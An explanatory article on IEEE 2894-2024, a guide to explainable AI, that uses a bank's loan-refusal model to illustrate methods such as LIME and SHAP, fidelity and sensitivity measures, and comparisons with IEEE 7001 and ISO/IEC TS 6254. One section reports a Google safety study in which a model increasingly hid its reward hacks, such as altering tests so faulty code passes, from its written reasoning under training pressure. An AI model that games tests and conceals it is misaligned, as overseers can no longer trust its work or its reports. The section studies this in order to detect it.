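# IEEE 2894-2024, the guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI

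## What the guide is and whom it is for

IEEE 2894-2024 is a 55-page guide to building explanations into artificial intelligence systems and judging how good those explanations are. Its full title is *IEEE Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards, including those for Ethernet. Following the guide is voluntary. IEEE charges for the text, so people who haven't bought it have to rely on IEEE's own descriptions and on researchers who quote it. The fullest outside account is in *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way of managing quality in high-risk AI systems and compares it with the guide, giving page numbers.

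The guide addresses the difficulty of explaining why an AI model produced a particular result. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to score new applications from 0 to 1, using each applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and several dozen other facts. The bank lends at 0.50 and above, so it refuses an applicant who scores 0.41. The loan officer can see the model's inputs and output, but the model computes the score using perhaps millions of numbers set during training, and nobody could learn from reading them why this applicant fell short. Engineers call such a model a black box. *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (Wang, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021), a survey for researchers on mobile networks, associates the problem especially with the most accurate models, which are highly complex internally.

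Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output, or how it works in general. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application. The bank could replace the model with one that people can read, such as a short decision tree, and follow the branches that led to a refusal. Specialists call this an ante-hoc explanation. Or it could keep the model and apply a separate method after training, which gives a post-hoc explanation. A common post-hoc result is a feature attribution, a number for each input that measures how much it raised or lowered the output. If the average applicant scores 0.60, the attribution might show that existing debts lowered this applicant's score by 0.20, a short time in the job lowered it by another 0.08, and a good income raised it by 0.09, giving a score of 0.41. A loan officer can use this explanation if it matches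 what the model really did.

Explanations can also take the form of text, pictures or rules, and Wang and colleagues point out that many AI decisions don't need one. Explanations are needed when the stakes are high, when developers are looking for faults, or when the law requires reasons. IEEE (2024) makes a broader case for the guide in its abstract, arguing that machine learning achieved its recent successes by giving up explainability, and that this leaves systems vulnerable to bad data, poor model design and public distrust, and has legal implications.

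### What IEEE means by a guide

People tend to call any numbered IEEE document a standard, and IEEE's own web page lists 2894 as an "Active Standard". IEEE also uses the word more narrowly, for the strictest of three grades of document. IEEE PES PSRC's *"Standards" Word Usage*, a set of slides from an IEEE committee on power systems, defines the three grades. A standard contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice contains the procedures and positions that IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternative approaches to good practice without making a clear-cut recommendation among them.

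IEEE standards, recommended practices and guides use different verbs. According to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, mandatory requirements generally use "shall" and recommended practices normally use "should". *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, a clause of IEEE's style manual, defines these verbs. "Shall" permits no deviation by anyone who wants to conform, while "should" marks one course as particularly suitable or preferred without requiring it. "May" and "can" express permission and possibility, and they suit a guide best. For example, a standard might state that a lender shall give every refused applicant the main reasons for the score, a recommended practice that the lender should, and a guide that the lender may do so in any of several ways.

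IEEE 2894-2024 is a guide and sets no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it as it can with a standard that does, such as IEEE 7001. A supplier can truthfully claim to have used the guide, but that claim alone does not show which suggestions it followed. The published scope uses the word "requirements" in a phrase about providing understandable explanations in different uses. In a guide, the word probably refers to needs that arise in healthcare or finance, not to duties for the reader.

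### From WeBank's project to the published text

The project began in China, led by WeBank, which Cheng (2020) describes in *Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved* as China's first digital bank. IEEE SA (2020), the association within IEEE that runs its standards work, recorded the approval of project P2894 on 3 June 2020, already titled as a guide. The working group first met in late July 2020 with 21 institutions, among them Tencent, Huawei, the retailer JD and the education company Squirrel AI. The members elected Lixin Fan, a principal scientist in WeBank's AI department, as chair. The vice-chair, Chen Yixing, was chief data officer at China Asset Management, so both officers came from finance, one of the two fields named in the published scope.

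IEEE had only given permission to start writing a guide, so Cheng's report in *China Daily* overstated the project when it presented it as the world's first industry standard specifically to solve the black box problem.

IEEE's site gives a later date, 29 June 2023, for the approval of the project authorisation request (PAR), the form that permits work on a document to begin. IEEE was changing an existing authorisation that day, since the board's record lists P2894 among the "Modified PARs" (IEEE SA, 2023). The working group therefore had longer to produce the text than the site's date implies, which would be less than eight months. The project had also moved between committees of the Computer Society, from the one on learning technology in 2020 to the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee by June 2023. IEEE's record does not include a reason for the modification. The move may be the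 only reason, though the project's scope was also reworded at around this time.

A ninth draft, IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed on 1 August 2023. At 51 pages, it was nearly as long as the final text, and its statements of scope and purpose differ from the published ones only in minor wording. The board approved the guide on 15 February 2024, three years and eight months after the project began (IEEE SA, 2024), and IEEE published it on 30 August 2024. The guide's survey of methods is therefore best read as describing the field up to early 2024.

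No revision appears to be under way. In November 2025, IEEE's page listed the guide as active and showed no current projects for the working group. IEEE makes a document inactive if it goes ten years without a revision, so this one would become inactive in 2034 unless it is revised.

The guide does not appear to be free. In April 2026 a reseller was selling IEEE's guide (2024) for 83 US dollars, and the Swedish standards institute was selling it for 1,142 kronor. IEEE gives away some of its standards on AI ethics and governance through a programme. When it launched the programme, IEEE (2023) said it would add more titles in later years but did not name them. That announcement came more than a year before the board approved 2894, so readers may want to check whether the programme now includes the guide before paying for it.

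### What it covers, and how the plan changed

According to IEEE's sales description (IEEE, 2024), the guide's scope covers the requirements for explanations that people can understand in different uses (such as healthcare and finance), tools for explaining a model, and measures for evaluating AI systems.

The working group started with a somewhat different plan for IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue of AI standards, still lists the earlier scope and purpose in its entry for the guide, with a 2022 copyright line. The table compares that wording with what IEEE published.

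| | Earlier project wording | Published wording |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Help people adopt XAI | Make AI systems more trustworthy by using XAI |
| Definition of XAI | Part of the scope | Missing from the scope, though IEEE's abstract still promises it |
| Uses | Scenarios that need XAI, with no examples | Requirements in different uses, such as healthcare and finance |
| Methods | Categories of XAI techniques | Tools for giving a model "tenable explanations" |
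| Evaluation | Performance of XAI in real application systems | Measures for AI systems, including accuracy, safety, security and privacy |
| Who should understand | End-users, decision makers, regulators and system developers | "All stakeholders of AI systems" |
| Law and ethics | Meeting applicable privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and regulatory requirements | Principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency |

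The last two rows matter most for anyone who hopes to use the guide as evidence of good conduct. The 2022 purpose was to help ensure that machine learning would be explainable to four named groups while also meeting regulatory requirements. The published purpose no longer mentions regulators or regulation separately. It has the more modest aims of making XAI methods easier to adopt and compare, and presenting typical situations in which they are valuable. IEEE has not explained the change, which need not mean that the working group lost interest in the law. The 2022 wording is still easy to find online, but citing it as a description of the finished document would be inaccurate.

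For the row on evaluation, the quotations from the guide are better evidence than its published scope. The scope lists availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, which are all qualities of an AI system. A model can have every one of them and still come with a useless explanation. An undated version of the scope, in a European standards catalogue's entry for IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists only accuracy, privacy and security. Elia and colleagues, who worked from the text of the guide, report that it also includes measures of the explanation, among them fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does.

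### Who works from the guide and who receives the explanations

IEEE's abstract calls the guide a technological blueprint for "building, deploying and managing machine learning models", so its intended users are the people who do those jobs. At the bank they would include the data scientist who trains the scoring model, the engineer who connects it to the loan system and the manager who is responsible for it afterwards. A refused applicant does not need to buy the 55-page technical document to find out why the loan was refused.

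The applicant is a stakeholder, meaning a person or body that is owed an explanation or would find one useful. The four groups in the earlier purpose (end-users, decision makers, regulators and system developers) were all stakeholders. System developers are also intended users of the guide, because they apply its methods and then read the explanations to find faults in their own work.

In the guide, as Elia and colleagues describe it, an explanation depends on what it covers, how it reaches people and whom it addresses, which may be the developer, the customer or the subject. The developer is involved from the start, checking the data before there is a model and deciding whether to build explanations in during training. The customer and the subject join once the model exists and help evaluate the choice of explanation. This gives the people who receive an explanation a say in whether it is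 good, which a purely mathematical test would not.

Elia and colleagues quote the guide's definition of only one of the three roles, AI subjects, which are "organizations or entities who are impacted by the AI products or services". They do not quote a definition of the customer, but given the definition of the subject, the word most naturally means whoever buys or uses the AI system. This can be confusing in the loan example, because on this reading the bank is the customer and the applicant is the subject, while in everyday speech the applicant is the bank's customer.

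The three would ask different questions about the same refusal. The developer, who may work for the bank or an outside supplier, wants to know whether the model behaved sensibly. If the large deduction for debts came from a loan the applicant had repaid years ago, the fault is probably in the data. If it came from a quirk of the model, other applicants are getting wrong scores too. A developer can use a long technical explanation with figures for every input.

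The bank has to decide whether to stand by the result. Its loan officer needs to know which facts counted most, whether the bank is willing to base a refusal on them, and whether a similar applicant last week was treated the same way. The officer needs the two or three inputs that decided the result, in words fit to repeat to the applicant, rather than a page of attributions for sixty inputs, which would be of little help at the counter.

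The applicant wants to know why the bank said no, whether the information it used was correct, and what would have to change for the answer to be yes. The applicant does not need to understand how the model works in general. An explanation that is good enough for the developer could easily be useless to the applicant if it names an input, such as "utilisation ratio", that the applicant has never heard of and cannot check. The applicant may also be a business, since the quoted definition covers organisations.

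A regulator would look at the pattern across thousands of refusals rather than at a single one. Wang and colleagues give an example from their own field, in which legal auditors use LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, to check whether the inputs that weighed most in a decision contain private information such as race, gender or nationality. Elia and colleagues do not mention a separate role for regulators in the guide, but they report that it includes an assessment by users of regulatory compliance, based on what they know of their rights. This is a weak safeguard if nobody else is checking, because an applicant who does not know that the law entitles them to reasons will not recognise a breach when the bank gives none.

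## How the framework works, from choosing an explanation to testing it

According to Elia and colleagues, a developer using the guide starts by asking what to explain, how and to whom, which the guide calls content, communication and stakeholders. The framework then sets out who should handle explanations at each stage of the project and how to judge the result.

A lending project might need to explain one refusal (a local explanation) or the model's behaviour across all applicants (a global explanation). The question of how to explain covers both the method that produces the explanation and the form it takes, such as a sentence, a chart or a list of figures. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a design for software that serves explanations, cites research in which long lists of inputs and complicated graphics overloaded readers, while oversimplified explanations made them lose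 trust in the system.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) proposes a separate method for designing explanations. The method covers almost the same questions but starts with the audience, because most technical work on XAI assumes a generic user. That order seems safer, since a team that considers the audience last may already have picked a method that suits only its own engineers.

### Who acts at each stage

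The guide describes three stages. In pre-modeling, the developer checks the data. In modeling, the developer may build explanations into the model. In post-modeling, the developer explains the trained model, and the bank and the applicant help evaluate the result. Checking the data belongs in a framework for explanations because an explanation can be accurate about the model and still mislead people about the world. If a bank's records show debts that customers repaid years ago, an accurate explanation will show that the model counted those debts. Gaps in the data can also affect users much later. Elia and colleagues give the example of a medical system trained mostly on men, which could warn the physician when the patient is a woman.

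The drawback of this timetable is that people outside the development team come in late. If applicants find the explanations useless, the bank has already paid for the model and would have to train again to switch to one that people can read. Labarta and colleagues describe a similar bias among companies, which tend to serve technical staff before end users and use explanations of single decisions mainly for debugging. A bank could avoid some of the cost by showing applicants mock explanations before training a model.

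### The families of methods

According to IEEE's abstract, the guide covers the types of XAI method and the situations each type suits. The table lists the families that Elia and colleagues mention in their description of the guide. The lending examples are illustrations.

| Family | What the developer does | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | Improves the training data | Corrects records of repaid debts |
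| Ante-hoc | Builds a model that people can follow | Trains a short decision tree |
| Post-hoc | Explains a model after training it | Applies LIME or SHAP to a black box |
| Model-specific | Uses the inner workings of one kind of model | Calculates gradients in a neural network |

The families overlap because "post-hoc" describes when a method is applied, while "model-specific" describes which models it works on. Gradient-based methods are usually both. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and a developer can calculate it from the network's internal equations. If the gradient for an applicant's debt ratio is −3, raising the ratio by one percentage point lowers the score by roughly three points. This calculation requires access to the network's internals, which a bank that rents its model from a supplier may not have.

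Ante-hoc models can be more complex than a decision tree. Elia and colleagues describe neural networks with a "prototype layer", which classify a new case by comparing it with stored typical cases. A bank using such a network could show an applicant's file beside the typical default it resembled. Elia and colleagues recommend ante-hoc models wherever the task allows, because the explanation is part of the calculation and so is less likely to misrepresent it. They also acknowledge that there can be a trade-off between explainability and performance in deep networks.

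### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods that work on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs. LIME explains one decision at a time, in the following steps:

1. Take the applicant's data and make many slightly altered copies, with a little more income here or a little less debt there.
2. Run the real model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give the copies closest to the real applicant the most weight.
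4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of the inputs.
5. Use the weights in the formula as the explanation.

The result assumes that the model behaves almost like a straight line near this applicant, and it depends on which copies the software happened to make. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a 2025 article on explainable AI in surgery, rates LIME as highly sensitive to changes in the data and inconsistent across similar cases, and SHAP as more stable.

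SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. It starts from the average score and reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how far each fact moves the prediction. The order affects the answer, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose revealing the debts first lowers the score by 50, and then revealing the income lowers it by another 15. In the opposite order, income lowers it by 25 and debts by 40. Averaging the two orders gives −45 for debts and −20 for income, which add up to the full change of −65.

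With sixty inputs there are far too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. The common versions also treat the inputs as independent of one another. They hide a fact by replacing it with values from other applicants, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's scores for these applicants then affect the explanation given for a real one.

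### A worked refusal

The following example does not come from the guide. An opaque credit model gives an average score of 600, and the bank lends at 560 or above. A simple formula approximates the model for inputs close to one applicant's. Each feature's attribution is its weight in the formula multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
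|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 2 | −20 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 45 | 30 | −3 | −45 |
| Years in the job | 6 | 4 | 5 | +10 |

The formula gives 600 − 20 − 45 + 10 = 545, so the bank refuses, and the debt ratio is the main reason. (The example assumes that the formula still gives 600 for an average applicant, which a formula fitted near one person might not do.)

The applicant is 15 points short. Lowering the debt ratio to 40 would cut the deduction for debts from 45 to 30 and raise the score to the required 560. An income of 47.5 or nine years in the job would have the same effect. Before the loan officer tells the applicant any of this, the bank has to run the changed application through the real model, because the formula only approximates it. If the real score at a debt ratio of 40 were 552, the applicant would pay off debts on the bank's advice and be refused again.

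### Measuring whether the explanation is good

Elia and colleagues report that the guide includes qualitative, quantitative, subjective and objective measures. Their two accounts group these differently, but the clearer one ties subjective measures to usability and objective measures to the quality of the explanation itself. The distinction between qualitative and quantitative measures is best treated separately. For example, an interview with refused applicants and their average rating out of five are both subjective measures, but the interview is qualitative and the rating is quantitative.

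Fidelity is an objective measure, and one simple way to calculate it is to count how often the formula and the real model agree. Suppose the bank compares their decisions on 50 cases similar to the applicant's. If they agree on 46, fidelity is 46/50, or 0.92. A high score can be misleading, so the bank should also check how many of the 50 cases the real model approved and how many it refused. If it refused 46, a formula that refused everybody would also score 0.92 without explaining any of the decisions.

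Sensitivity, in the guide's wording as quoted by Elia and colleagues, concerns how much a small disturbance from the "test point" affects the interpretation. In the loan example, the test point is the applicant. If the applicant's debt ratio rises from 45 to 46, its attribution moves from −45 to −48, a change of 3. To judge whether that is large, the bank can compare it with the overall size of the explanation, measured as the length of the vector of three attributions, √(20² + 45² + 10²), or about 50.2. The change is small, at about 6% of that length.

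This calculation keeps the formula fixed, but a proper test would run LIME again on the altered application. Suppose the new run gave income a weight of 4 and debts a weight of −2. The attributions would become −40, −32 and +10, a change of about 47%. The score would be 538, compared with 542 under the old formula. The bank would still refuse, but the main reason would now be income. An applicant who had spent a year paying off debts could reasonably feel misled. A low sensitivity figure doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, because a method that gave debts as the reason in every case would have perfect sensitivity.

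Elia and colleagues report no pass mark in the guide for either measure. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the field still lacks measures of explanation that work across different uses. They want standardised figures, but expect these to differ between fields and think human judgement should supplement them.

The guide also includes three tests of the model's transparency. Simulatability, as Elia and colleagues describe it, tests how the model's behaviour changes when the data change. (Elsewhere the word often means that a person could work through the whole calculation by hand.) Decomposability tests whether people can understand each component, and algorithmic transparency tests whether it is clear how particular combinations of inputs produce particular outputs. The loan formula passes all three easily, since anyone can read its weights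 and redo the sum. This does not make the credit model behind it more transparent, and a supplier who reported the formula's results as the model's would be misleading the bank.

### How another scheme compares with the guide

In February 2025, Elia and colleagues compared their own scheme, MQG4AI, with the guide and found that the two largely agree. A developer using MQG4AI records an explanation's purpose, which corresponds to what the guide calls content. The stakeholder follows from the purpose. The developer also records four details that correspond to what the guide calls communication: which models the method works on, whether it covers one decision or the whole model, what form the result takes, and whether the method is built into the model or applied afterward.

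The guide puts ante-hoc explanations in the modeling stage and post-hoc ones in post-modeling. MQG4AI puts both in post-modeling, because its designers treat building a model and explaining it as separate jobs that teams can do in parallel, though they concede that the two are more closely linked when the model is ante-hoc. The guide's division seems better for a bank that has yet to choose a model, since explaining a finished black box can't turn it into a decision tree. The difference hardly matters for a bank that has already bought a model.

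Their measure, robustness, which they treat as one way to calculate sensitivity, matches the guide's wording less closely than they suggest. Robustness compares explanations after the developer trains and tests the model on slightly different portions of the data, whereas the guide's wording concerns a small change to the case being explained. For example, an explanation could stay the same when an applicant's debts rise by a point and still change completely when the bank retrains its model.

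Elia and colleagues' comparison of the two schemes' categories was also purely conceptual, and they left a trial on a real medical project for future work. Their agreement with the guide is evidence that two groups of specialists divide the task in much the same way. They did not test whether developers who follow either scheme produce better explanations.

### Explanations that convince but are wrong

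Teodorescu and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which XAI tools wrongly indicate that a biased model is unbiased, but they give no figures for how often this happens. Two of them had previously used LIME to find bias in opaque models, so a tool that exposes bias in one case can miss it in another.

In the loan example, the tests could miss a factor the explanation omits. Suppose the real model also deducts 40 points for living in certain postcodes, and the formula leaves postcodes out. If all 50 comparison cases come from the applicant's own postcode, the deduction is the same for everyone and the formula can account for it in its other terms. Fidelity is still 0.92, sensitivity is still 6%, and the loan officer still finds the explanation clear. The guide's simulatability test could catch the problem, but only if the tester already suspected the postcode, changed it alone and ran the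 real model again.

Comparing explanations from two methods can reveal a problem. If LIME attributes a decision to debts and SHAP attributes it to income, the bank has reason to look further, even if each explanation does well on its own. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) discusses this "disagreement problem", in which separate explanations of the same model contradict each other. It proposes keeping one simple model that must match the black box on every recorded case and is corrected whenever it doesn't. Under that rule, matching 46 out of 50 cases is a failure. The paper demonstrates the idea on a neural network that classifies data in tables, and does not claim that even a perfect match would reveal how the network actually reaches its decisions.

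Elia and colleagues use a stricter test of fidelity than counting agreements. The developer trains a second model on data with scrambled outcomes, so that it learns nothing true about who repays, and then compares the explanations of the two models. If debts, income and years in the job come out in the same order of importance for both, the explanations don't depend on what the model learned, and so fail the test. A similar check uses a model with random internal settings. Elia and colleagues score fidelity as 0 or 1 and multiply it by robustness, which runs from 0 to 1, so an explanation that fails the checks scores 0 and one that passes scores the same as its robustness. They consider anything above 0.8 good. An explanation could pass these checks and still leave out the postcode.

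### Language models that explain themselves

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning the same way they generate any other text, so it is not guaranteed to match how they reached the answer, even though it looks like a direct explanation. Neither IEEE's abstract nor Elia and colleagues' account of the guide mentions this kind of explanation.

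In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures how often a model's written reasoning fails to mention its "reward hacks". These are shortcuts that earn a model credit in training without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

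Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that its behavior was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decrease. The figures come from one small run, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

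Most of the guide's measures would probably have missed the change. Users asked to rate the reasoning could not have noticed an omission, and might have preferred the cleaner version. Sensitivity would not help much, because a model that leaves out its shortcut every time is consistent. Fidelity, in the general sense of a match between explanation and model, did fail. But a tester can't measure that failure by counting agreements across 50 similar cases, because a paragraph of reasoning doesn't produce decisions to compare. Google could measure the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

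A bank could apply the same principle to a language model that writes "refused because of high debts". It could lower the debts, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model still refuses. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic do something similar when they investigate misconduct by models. They treat the written reasoning with caution and check how the behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the set-up. Such tests can expose a false reason that the model gave, but they are much less likely to find a true reason that it left out unless the tester already has some idea of what to look for.

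## How the guide differs from IEEE 7001 and other explainability standards

A bank that chose its explanations carefully and tested them as the guide suggests could still have no recognised way to prove this to anyone else. By contrast, IEEE 7001-2021, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, sets requirements that an outsider can check. IEEE (2022) published it in March 2022, more than five years after authorising the project, and offers it through its programme of free standards.

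*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how IEEE 7001 works. Alan Winfield chaired the working group, but the paper describes a draft. IEEE's descriptions of the published standard confirm the main structure, including the five groups of stakeholders and the testable levels. They do not reproduce the definitions or the wording of each level, which are in the standard's free text.

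### Two meanings of transparency

In the draft of 7001, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information from the system or its designers. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the extent to which the system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Explainability is therefore the part of transparency that non-experts can use. For example, a log that only engineers can read makes a loan system more transparent but not more explainable.

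How the guide uses the term XAI has to be inferred from descriptions of the guide. In IEEE's abstract, transparent and trustworthy AI is the goal, and XAI methods are the means of reaching it. Those methods also serve experts, since the developer is one of the guide's three roles. So a page of attributions that only a bank's data scientist understands would count as XAI under the guide but would hardly count as explainability under IEEE 7001.

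The documents also define transparency differently. The guide's three transparency tests, such as whether people can understand each component, apply to the model itself, while 7001 requires that somebody receive information. A bank that scored applicants with a short decision tree and kept the tree secret could pass the guide's tests while giving applicants no transparency in 7001's sense. A contract that promises a "transparent" system should specify which meaning applies.

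### How 7001 works

IEEE 7001 has a separate scale for each of five groups, because they need different things:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why.
- The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested the system and, at higher levels, access to material such as source code.
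- Accident investigators need a record of events, like an aircraft's flight recorder.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need all of this, plus evidence of how well the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each scale in IEEE 7001 runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. Every level above 0 describes something the system or its makers must provide, and the assessor decides whether it is demonstrably present. The working group chose this yes-or-no test because transparency, unlike energy consumption, cannot be measured directly.

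The table's levels for users come from Winfield and colleagues, who abbreviated them and applied them only to robots. The lending examples are illustrations.

| Level | Requirement for a robot | Possible equivalent for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The officer sees only the score |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A manual on how debts, income and other facts affect the score |
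| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A practice screen with invented applicants |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in displayed or spoken text | A button that gives the main reasons for a refusal |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A box for asking what the score would be at a lower debt ratio |
| 5 | Not defined | None |

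Levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may provide the simulation instead of the manual. For most other groups, a system has to meet the lower levels before it can reach a higher one. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard has five levels for every group. The working group may have defined level 5 for users after the paper appeared, or IEEE may have simplified its description of the standard.

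IEEE 7001 has two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment scores an existing system, and a System Transparency Specification sets the transparency levels for a new one before or during its design.

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate an assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with an internet connection, a chatbot and cameras for eyes. An earlier study of its ethical risks found that a child might come to believe the bear cared about them, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no record of events. For the assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the designers have since added a recorder.

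| Group | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate and descriptions of how the makers validated the bear |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | A study of ethical risks that they can consult |

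RoboTED gets its scores for users without any function that explains its actions. A system can therefore score respectably under IEEE 7001 without XAI, and a buyer who wants reasons for individual decisions has to look for level 3.

The paper's example specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner used in hospitals. The designers leave out levels 3 and 4 for users, and record as their reason that the robot has few behaviours and will indicate them with lights and sounds. A bank that left out level 3 for its loan officers would find the decision much harder to justify.

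A system needs only level 1 for one group to comply, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want suppliers to give the scores for each group instead. They recommend studying a system's ethical risks to decide which levels it needs.

### The same loan system under both documents

Both the guide and IEEE 7001 can apply to the bank's scoring model. IEEE's statement of purpose for the published 7001 mentions a credit scoring system whose mistake gets a loan application rejected, and a late draft of the standard included a credit scoring scenario, according to Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*.

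The guide would help the bank's team decide whether to explain individual refusals or the whole model, whether to train a readable model or apply a method such as LIME to a black box, and how to test the result, but it would not require any particular choice.

Under 7001, the bank would choose its levels and have to show that it had met them. If it claimed level 3 for loan officers, an assessor would expect a working function that gives reasons for a refusal. On the draft's scale for investigators, level 4 would require a log of inputs, decisions and the reasons for them. The standard would not help the bank produce those reasons, because it gives no advice on how to design transparency into a system.

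The guide gives a refused loan applicant a clearer role than the draft of IEEE 7001 does. It includes people affected by a system among those who help evaluate explanations, while the draft has no separate group for them. An applicant who uses the bank's website might count as a user under the draft, but one whose loan officer operates the system looks more like a member of the public, and the transparency levels for that group concern warnings and information about data. The bank could then score well for its officers without giving the applicant any reasons. It can avoid this by treating applicants as users in its specification.

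IEEE intended 7001 as an "umbrella" from which standards for particular fields could develop. A standard for finance could settle which group applicants belong to, but IEEE's page shows no further projects for the working group.

The guide is also more useful for judging whether the reasons a system gives are true. The draft of 7001 rules out false or deceptive information, but its test for level 3 is whether the system has a function that explains its actions. Suppose the bank's "why" button relies on the formula that agreed with the real model in 46 of 50 cases. An assessor could confirm that the button works without knowing whether its reasons are accurate. The guide's measures of fidelity and sensitivity would provide some of the missing evidence.

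A bank could combine the two documents in this order:

1. Write a 7001 specification that sets a level for each group and gives reasons for leaving out higher ones.
2. Use the guide to choose methods for the levels that require explanations.
3. Test the explanations for fidelity and sensitivity, and try them on loan officers and applicants.
4. Carry out a 7001 assessment of the finished system and attach the test results as evidence.

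IEEE does not prescribe this combination. No public description of either document indicates that it cites the other. IEEE 7001 could not have cited the finished guide, which IEEE approved more than two years later.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and two unfinished IEEE projects

The nearest equivalent to the guide is TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Both documents describe methods and the purposes they suit, but TS 6254 makes finer divisions than the guide's three roles and three stages. It has sections on the aims of AI users, developers, auditors, regulators and several other groups, and it follows a system from conception to retirement.

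It also defines explainability more broadly than 7001 does. A system is explainable if "a given human audience" can understand the reasons for its behaviour, and that audience may consist of experts.

Two parts of TS 6254 look especially useful to a team that already has the guide. Its list of methods includes "rationale generation", in which a model produces reasons along with its answer, as language models now often do. It also has an annex on concerns and limitations, which may partly answer Soler Garrido and colleagues' criticism that an earlier version of TS 6254 didn't discuss how mature the methods were or where they were known to fail.

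IEEE P2976, now titled *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is more ambitious. It would set mandatory and optional requirements for recognising a system as explainable, and would distinguish partial from full or strong explainability. The project is well behind schedule. When IEEE first authorised it in February 2021, as *Standard for XAI*, the working group expected to submit the text for final review in July 2024. IEEE approved the current authorisation on 4 November 2025, eight weeks before the original was due to expire. The scope no longer includes the machine-readable format for describing the requirements that was planned in 2021.

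The 2021 form also suggests that IEEE's explainability projects developed with little contact with one another. Under standards or projects with a similar scope, it lists a draft report from NIST, the US standards institute, and an online post from a web standards group. It omits P2894, which IEEE had authorised six months before the request, and P7001, which was then four years old.

A narrower IEEE project, P3820, is the *Standard for Explainability Capability Evaluation of Anti-Fraud Artificial intelligence (AI) Systems*. It would specify methods, indicators and procedures for evaluating the explainability of these systems. It could matter to a bank that blocks a customer's payment, but it would not cover an ordinary credit score.

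| Document | Subject | Does it bind those who claim conformity? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2894-2024 | Choosing and evaluating XAI methods | No, it sets no requirements | Published August 2024, active |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Levels of transparency for five groups | Yes, at the levels they claim | Published March 2022, active |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Methods for meeting different groups' needs | Its scope offers guidance and sets no levels | Published September 2025 |
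| IEEE P2976 | What makes a system explainable | It would set mandatory requirements | Unfinished, reauthorised November 2025 |
| IEEE P3820 | Evaluating explanations from anti-fraud systems | It would specify how to evaluate them, but its summary gives no pass mark | Unfinished, authorised June 2023 |

### Flexible guidance or testable requirements

The people who proposed P2976 wanted requirements because many products claimed to offer XAI and there was no common way to classify them. A guide can't solve that problem, because suppliers can say they used it whether they built and tested a readable model or added an unchecked LIME chart to a black box. Under IEEE 7001, both kinds of supplier would have to state their systems' transparency levels, and a missing "why" function would be obvious. Winfield and colleagues think an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps like this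 in machine-learning systems.

Requirements are hard to write for a field that is changing quickly. The 7001 working group chose levels that would push designers beyond what good systems already did, so some of the higher levels called for techniques that were not ready in 2021. The wording also had to suit everything from toys to medical software and still allow a yes-or-no answer. Soler Garrido and colleagues point out that terms such as "detailed" and "appropriate" leave room for dispute.

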